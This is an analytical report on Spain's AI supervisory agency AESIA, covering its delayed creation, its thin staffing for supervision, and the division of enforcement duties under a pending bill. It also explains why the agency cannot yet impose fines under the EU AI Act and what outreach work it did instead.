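According to AlgorithmWatch, David Cabo of Civio suspected in February 2023 that the government was rushing, and outsourcing AESIA's design so that the agency could open that year. Carme Artigas's team hoped, at best, to have the documents ready by June, leave the summer for the legal process and open AESIA in the autumn. The cabinet approved the statute on schedule, on 22 August. But AESIA got its director only in June 2024 and its first employees that summer, about nine months after the team had hoped to open it.

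The delays look worse against the deadlines in AESIA's initial action plan.

| Task | Deadline in the plan | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Operating plan for each subdirectorate | 22 November 2023 | The council chose the first sub-director in October 2024; the second post stayed empty until May 2025 |
| Full organisation chart | 3 December 2023 | AESIA had no director until June 2024 and two conflicting charts in August 2024 |
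| Proposal for a management contract | Three months after the council's first session | AESIA had yet to draft it in August 2024 |
| Full autonomy from the ministry | Six months after the start of operations | AESIA got its own budget in January 2026 |

AESIA's basic structure was still unsettled in August 2024, a year after the cabinet approved its statute. The plan's revision that month contains two different organization charts. One chapter gives the agency three subdirectorates, including one for supervision. Another describes the two subdirectorates in the statute, where supervision is part of a department that also handles certification.

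Some of the deadlines were unrealistic. The operating plans were due 11 days before the decree's last date for the council to meet and appoint a director, so AESIA could have complied fully with the decree and still missed the deadline for the plans. The target for autonomy is a better test, because it affected what the agency could do. AESIA missed it by about a year and a half. In June 2024 the ministry set a more modest aim, to start recruiting within weeks, and met it.

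AESIA was early relative to EU law. It already had a statute when the council appointed Belda as its director on 12 June 2024, and the AI Act is dated the following day. But its hiring then fell behind the Act's timetable. The Act's bans began to apply on 2 February 2025, and AESIA opened its competition for four system analysts three weeks later. When the rules on national authorities and fines followed in August, it had about 30 employees and had not filled any of the 19 permanent contract posts it had advertised that spring.

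In June 2025, Belda said AESIA would be ready to enforce the Act on schedule, while other European countries were calling for delays (Bertuzzi, 2025, *Spain will be ready to enforce EU AI Act without delays*). AESIA plausibly had enough staff to enforce the bans, which then covered only eight practices. It was much less likely to have enough for high-risk systems, a far larger field whose rules were due to apply in August 2026.

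The EU postponed those rules, which gave AESIA more time before it faced that test. New transparency obligations took effect in August 2026, but protections against AI tools used in employment and migration were delayed (de la Serna, 2026, *El reglamento europeo de IA llega a su aplicación general*).

### How many people for supervision?

On 4 November 2024, 18 deputies of the Popular Party, the main opposition party, submitted three written questions about AESIA. They had an obvious political interest in embarrassing the government, but the government's answer included a verifiable figure of 80 employees, which AESIA failed to reach by the end of 2025.

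The total matters less than how few of the planned posts were for supervision. AESIA's plan divides them as follows.

| Unit | First year | From 2024 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Director's office | 6 | 9 |
| Testing and sandboxes | 3 | 7 |
| Supervision | 3 | – |
| Outreach and debate on AI | 3 | – |
| Certification, supervision, trends and training | – | 8 |
| General Secretariat and its divisions | 7 | 17 |
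| Total | 22 | 41 |

The plan gives the first-year total as 23, probably because the drafters changed the structure and forgot to change the sum. The table of 41 posts has two subdirectorates and four administrative divisions. At the first-year staffing of three posts per subdirectorate and two per division, that structure would have had 23 people. The revision added a subdirectorate (three posts) and removed two divisions (four posts), which makes 22.

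The supervision unit would have started with a head, one specialist and a secretary. The plan gives it 13 duties. It would have to design Spain's supervision scheme, analyse the market, inspect public and private AI systems, and investigate cases that could lead to fines. It would also handle serious incidents and complaints, coordinate the other Spanish authorities, and write annual reports for the EU, including one on prohibited practices. Two people and a secretary could perhaps have drafted the scheme and the reports in a year, but they could not also have inspected many systems.

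The rest of the first-year staff would not have helped much. Of the 22 posts, eight were for managers, seven for secretaries, four for outside advisers and only three for specialists. The director's office had twice as many people as the supervision unit.

The 41 posts planned from 2024 were hardly better for supervision, which had no unit of its own. It belonged to a subdirectorate of eight people with four departments, an average of one and a half people per department without the head and the secretary. Almost two thirds of the posts, 26 of the 41, were in the director's office, the General Secretariat or its divisions. That is too much management and administration for a supervisor, even though a small agency needs someone to run its payroll and contracts, and the four people in the legal division would also have worked on penalty cases.

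The plan set the figure of 41 on the condition that AESIA's duties did not grow, but the revised text gives the agency an AI safety institute and a national certification centre, with no posts for either. The head of the centre would choose its members from AESIA's existing staff, so the people who certified a high-risk system before it went on sale could be close colleagues of those who inspected it afterwards.

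The plan provided for three specialists in the first year, but AESIA's recruitment calls of early 2025 included nine clearly technical posts. In August 2026 the agency also advertised for someone to coordinate a team of inspectors. It is unclear how many of its roughly 30 employees in August 2025 worked on supervision.

Two years earlier, Artigas had wanted to automate as much of the monitoring as possible. Her department commissioned a web tool that would analyse a system's code and datasets, and that companies could use to assess themselves. This might have let a small staff monitor more systems. But Amparo Alonso Betanzos, an AI researcher on the government's advisory board, told AlgorithmWatch that only some of the work could be automated. Software can check which data and variables a system uses more easily than it can check how people interact with the system.

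Other critics in the same article worried more about who would work at AESIA than about how many. The government was then planning for 40 officials with technical, administrative and legal backgrounds. Judith Membrives, a digital rights activist, asked how they would observe the social impact of AI without colleagues from the humanities or social sciences. Carlos Ruiz de Toledo, Artigas's legal adviser, did not rule out bringing in outsiders, but said it would be hard to justify in a public body. AESIA later opened many posts to people outside the civil service. None of the specialist posts in its 2025 competition was for social impact or ethics, although some of the general graduates may have that background.

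Albert Sabater, who directs an AI ethics observatory in Catalonia, wanted civil society to have more influence. More than 50 organisations had asked in September 2022 to take part in designing the agency. Artigas's team met some of them, but had not contacted them again four months later. These critics could judge only the plans, because AESIA did not yet have a statute. The statute later gave outside experts one of the nine seats on the Governing Council, which did little to meet the demand for more civil society influence.

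Spain's bill to implement the AI Act, *Proyecto de Ley Orgánica para el buen uso y la gobernanza* (Boletín Oficial de las Cortes Generales, 2026), would limit AESIA's workload by dividing supervision among several authorities. The data protection agency would supervise AI for border control and for biometric identification and categorisation, and the General Council of the Judiciary would supervise AI used in the justice system. The European Commission is responsible for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots.

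The government's reasons for this division include independence as well as expertise. The AI Act requires special guarantees of independence from the supervisors of AI used in law enforcement, border control, justice and democratic processes. AESIA would struggle to offer them because its president is a senior ministry official.

Under the bill, AESIA would supervise whatever is not assigned to another authority. It could also temporarily take over from a product-safety authority that reported it lacked the resources to do its job. This role is ambitious for AESIA, which filled none of its posts in regulated sectors, industry and energy.

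AESIA must also assess whether its money and staff are adequate and report the result to the European authorities, a task the plan assigns to the agency's budget division. An honest assessment would be more useful than another headcount target, particularly if it counted inspectors separately from other staff.

### Why AESIA could not impose fines

In the same reply to the Popular Party, the Spanish government said AESIA would be able to inspect prohibited practices from 2 February 2025 and would have full power to impose penalties from 2 August 2025. *España tiene un inspector de la IA con poder para multar*, a September 2026 news article in El Plural, describes that power as already in force, with fines of up to €35 million.

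AESIA almost certainly could not have imposed fines lawfully without the new law. The AI Act applies directly in every member state and sets maximum fines, but it leaves each country to write its own rules on penalties. In Spain, a public body can impose a fine only if a law defines the infringement, the penalty and the procedure. The Ministerio para la Transformación Digital y de la Función Pública explained this in its press release on the bill, *El Gobierno aprueba el proyecto de ley que garantizará una supervisión humana* (2026). AESIA's statute is a royal decree, which ranks below a law, so a company that AESIA fined without the new law would have had a strong case in court.

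In its answer of December 2024, the government probably assumed that parliament would pass the law by August 2025. The cabinet approved a first draft on 11 March 2025 but did not approve the final bill until 26 May 2026, more than 14 months later. On 8 June the Bureau of the Congress of Deputies, which manages the chamber's business, sent the bill to the committee on the economy, trade and digital transformation. Deputies had until 30 June to propose amendments. Congreso de los Diputados' *Proyecto de Ley Orgánica para el buen uso y la gobernanza* (2026), a background dossier from August, lists no step after the referral.

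The bill is an organic law, so it needs an absolute majority in Congress. That is difficult to get for a government that has not passed a budget since December 2022.

If it passes, the bill would classify infringements as minor, serious or very serious. Maximum fines would range from €500,000 or 0.5% of turnover for the least serious cases to €35 million or 7% of turnover for the most serious. Companies could pay less if they settled quickly or corrected the problem, and the authorities would take the size of small firms into account.

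On 1 August 2025, the day before the EU AI Act's rules on national authorities began to apply, AESIA wrote that it "will be designated" as Spain's main market surveillance authority. It did not yet have the formal role on which its enforcement powers under the Act depend. It still had the powers in its own statute, but it is doubtful how far these allowed it to go beyond investigating and advising private companies.

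Belda's assurance of June 2025 therefore left out something he did not control, AESIA's power to punish violations. More inspectors would have helped the agency find violations, but could not have given it that power. The cabinet and parliament were responsible for the delay in granting it.

### What AESIA did instead

AESIA spent much of its first year explaining the rules. In its August 2025 review, it counted more than 100 events and 12,000 "impacts", which it did not define. It had opened a mailbox for questions from people and companies. It also helped represent Spain in about 20 working groups set up by the EU's AI Office, and Spain sent the maximum number of participants to them.

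AESIA published figures for its events but not for its supervision. It said it was monitoring the Spanish market for possible prohibited systems, but it didn't give a number of inspections or describe any case. The omission is notable because the action plan includes measures of this work, including the annual number of supervisory actions, penalty proceedings and reports on AI systems.

Teaching companies the rules before punishing them is a sensible way to begin, particularly for a supervisor that cannot impose fines. More than 100 events show that the agency was busy, but they don't show whether companies had stopped using prohibited systems.

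Some of the work that might have given AESIA experience went to others. In early 2023, the government planned for Artigas's team and outside companies to carry out "informal audits" of high-risk systems and hand the results to AESIA. The agency's review does not mention these audits. The ministry set up Spain's first regulatory sandbox, but AESIA will run the compulsory national one under the bill.

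The ministry also continued to publish the kind of guidance that the plan assigns to AESIA. In November 2026, for example, it published *Guía para la adopción ética de la inteligencia artificial* (Ministerio para la Transformación Digital y de la Función Pública, 2026), a guide for public administrations.

By then Alberto Gago had been AESIA's director for most of a year. Europa Press' *El director de la Aesia rechaza que la IA esté "desbocada"* (2026) reports that in September he rejected the idea that AI was out of control and called for more transparency and responsibility. The Act's new transparency obligations had begun to apply in August, but the bill that would let AESIA fine companies for breaking them had only reached committee that summer.
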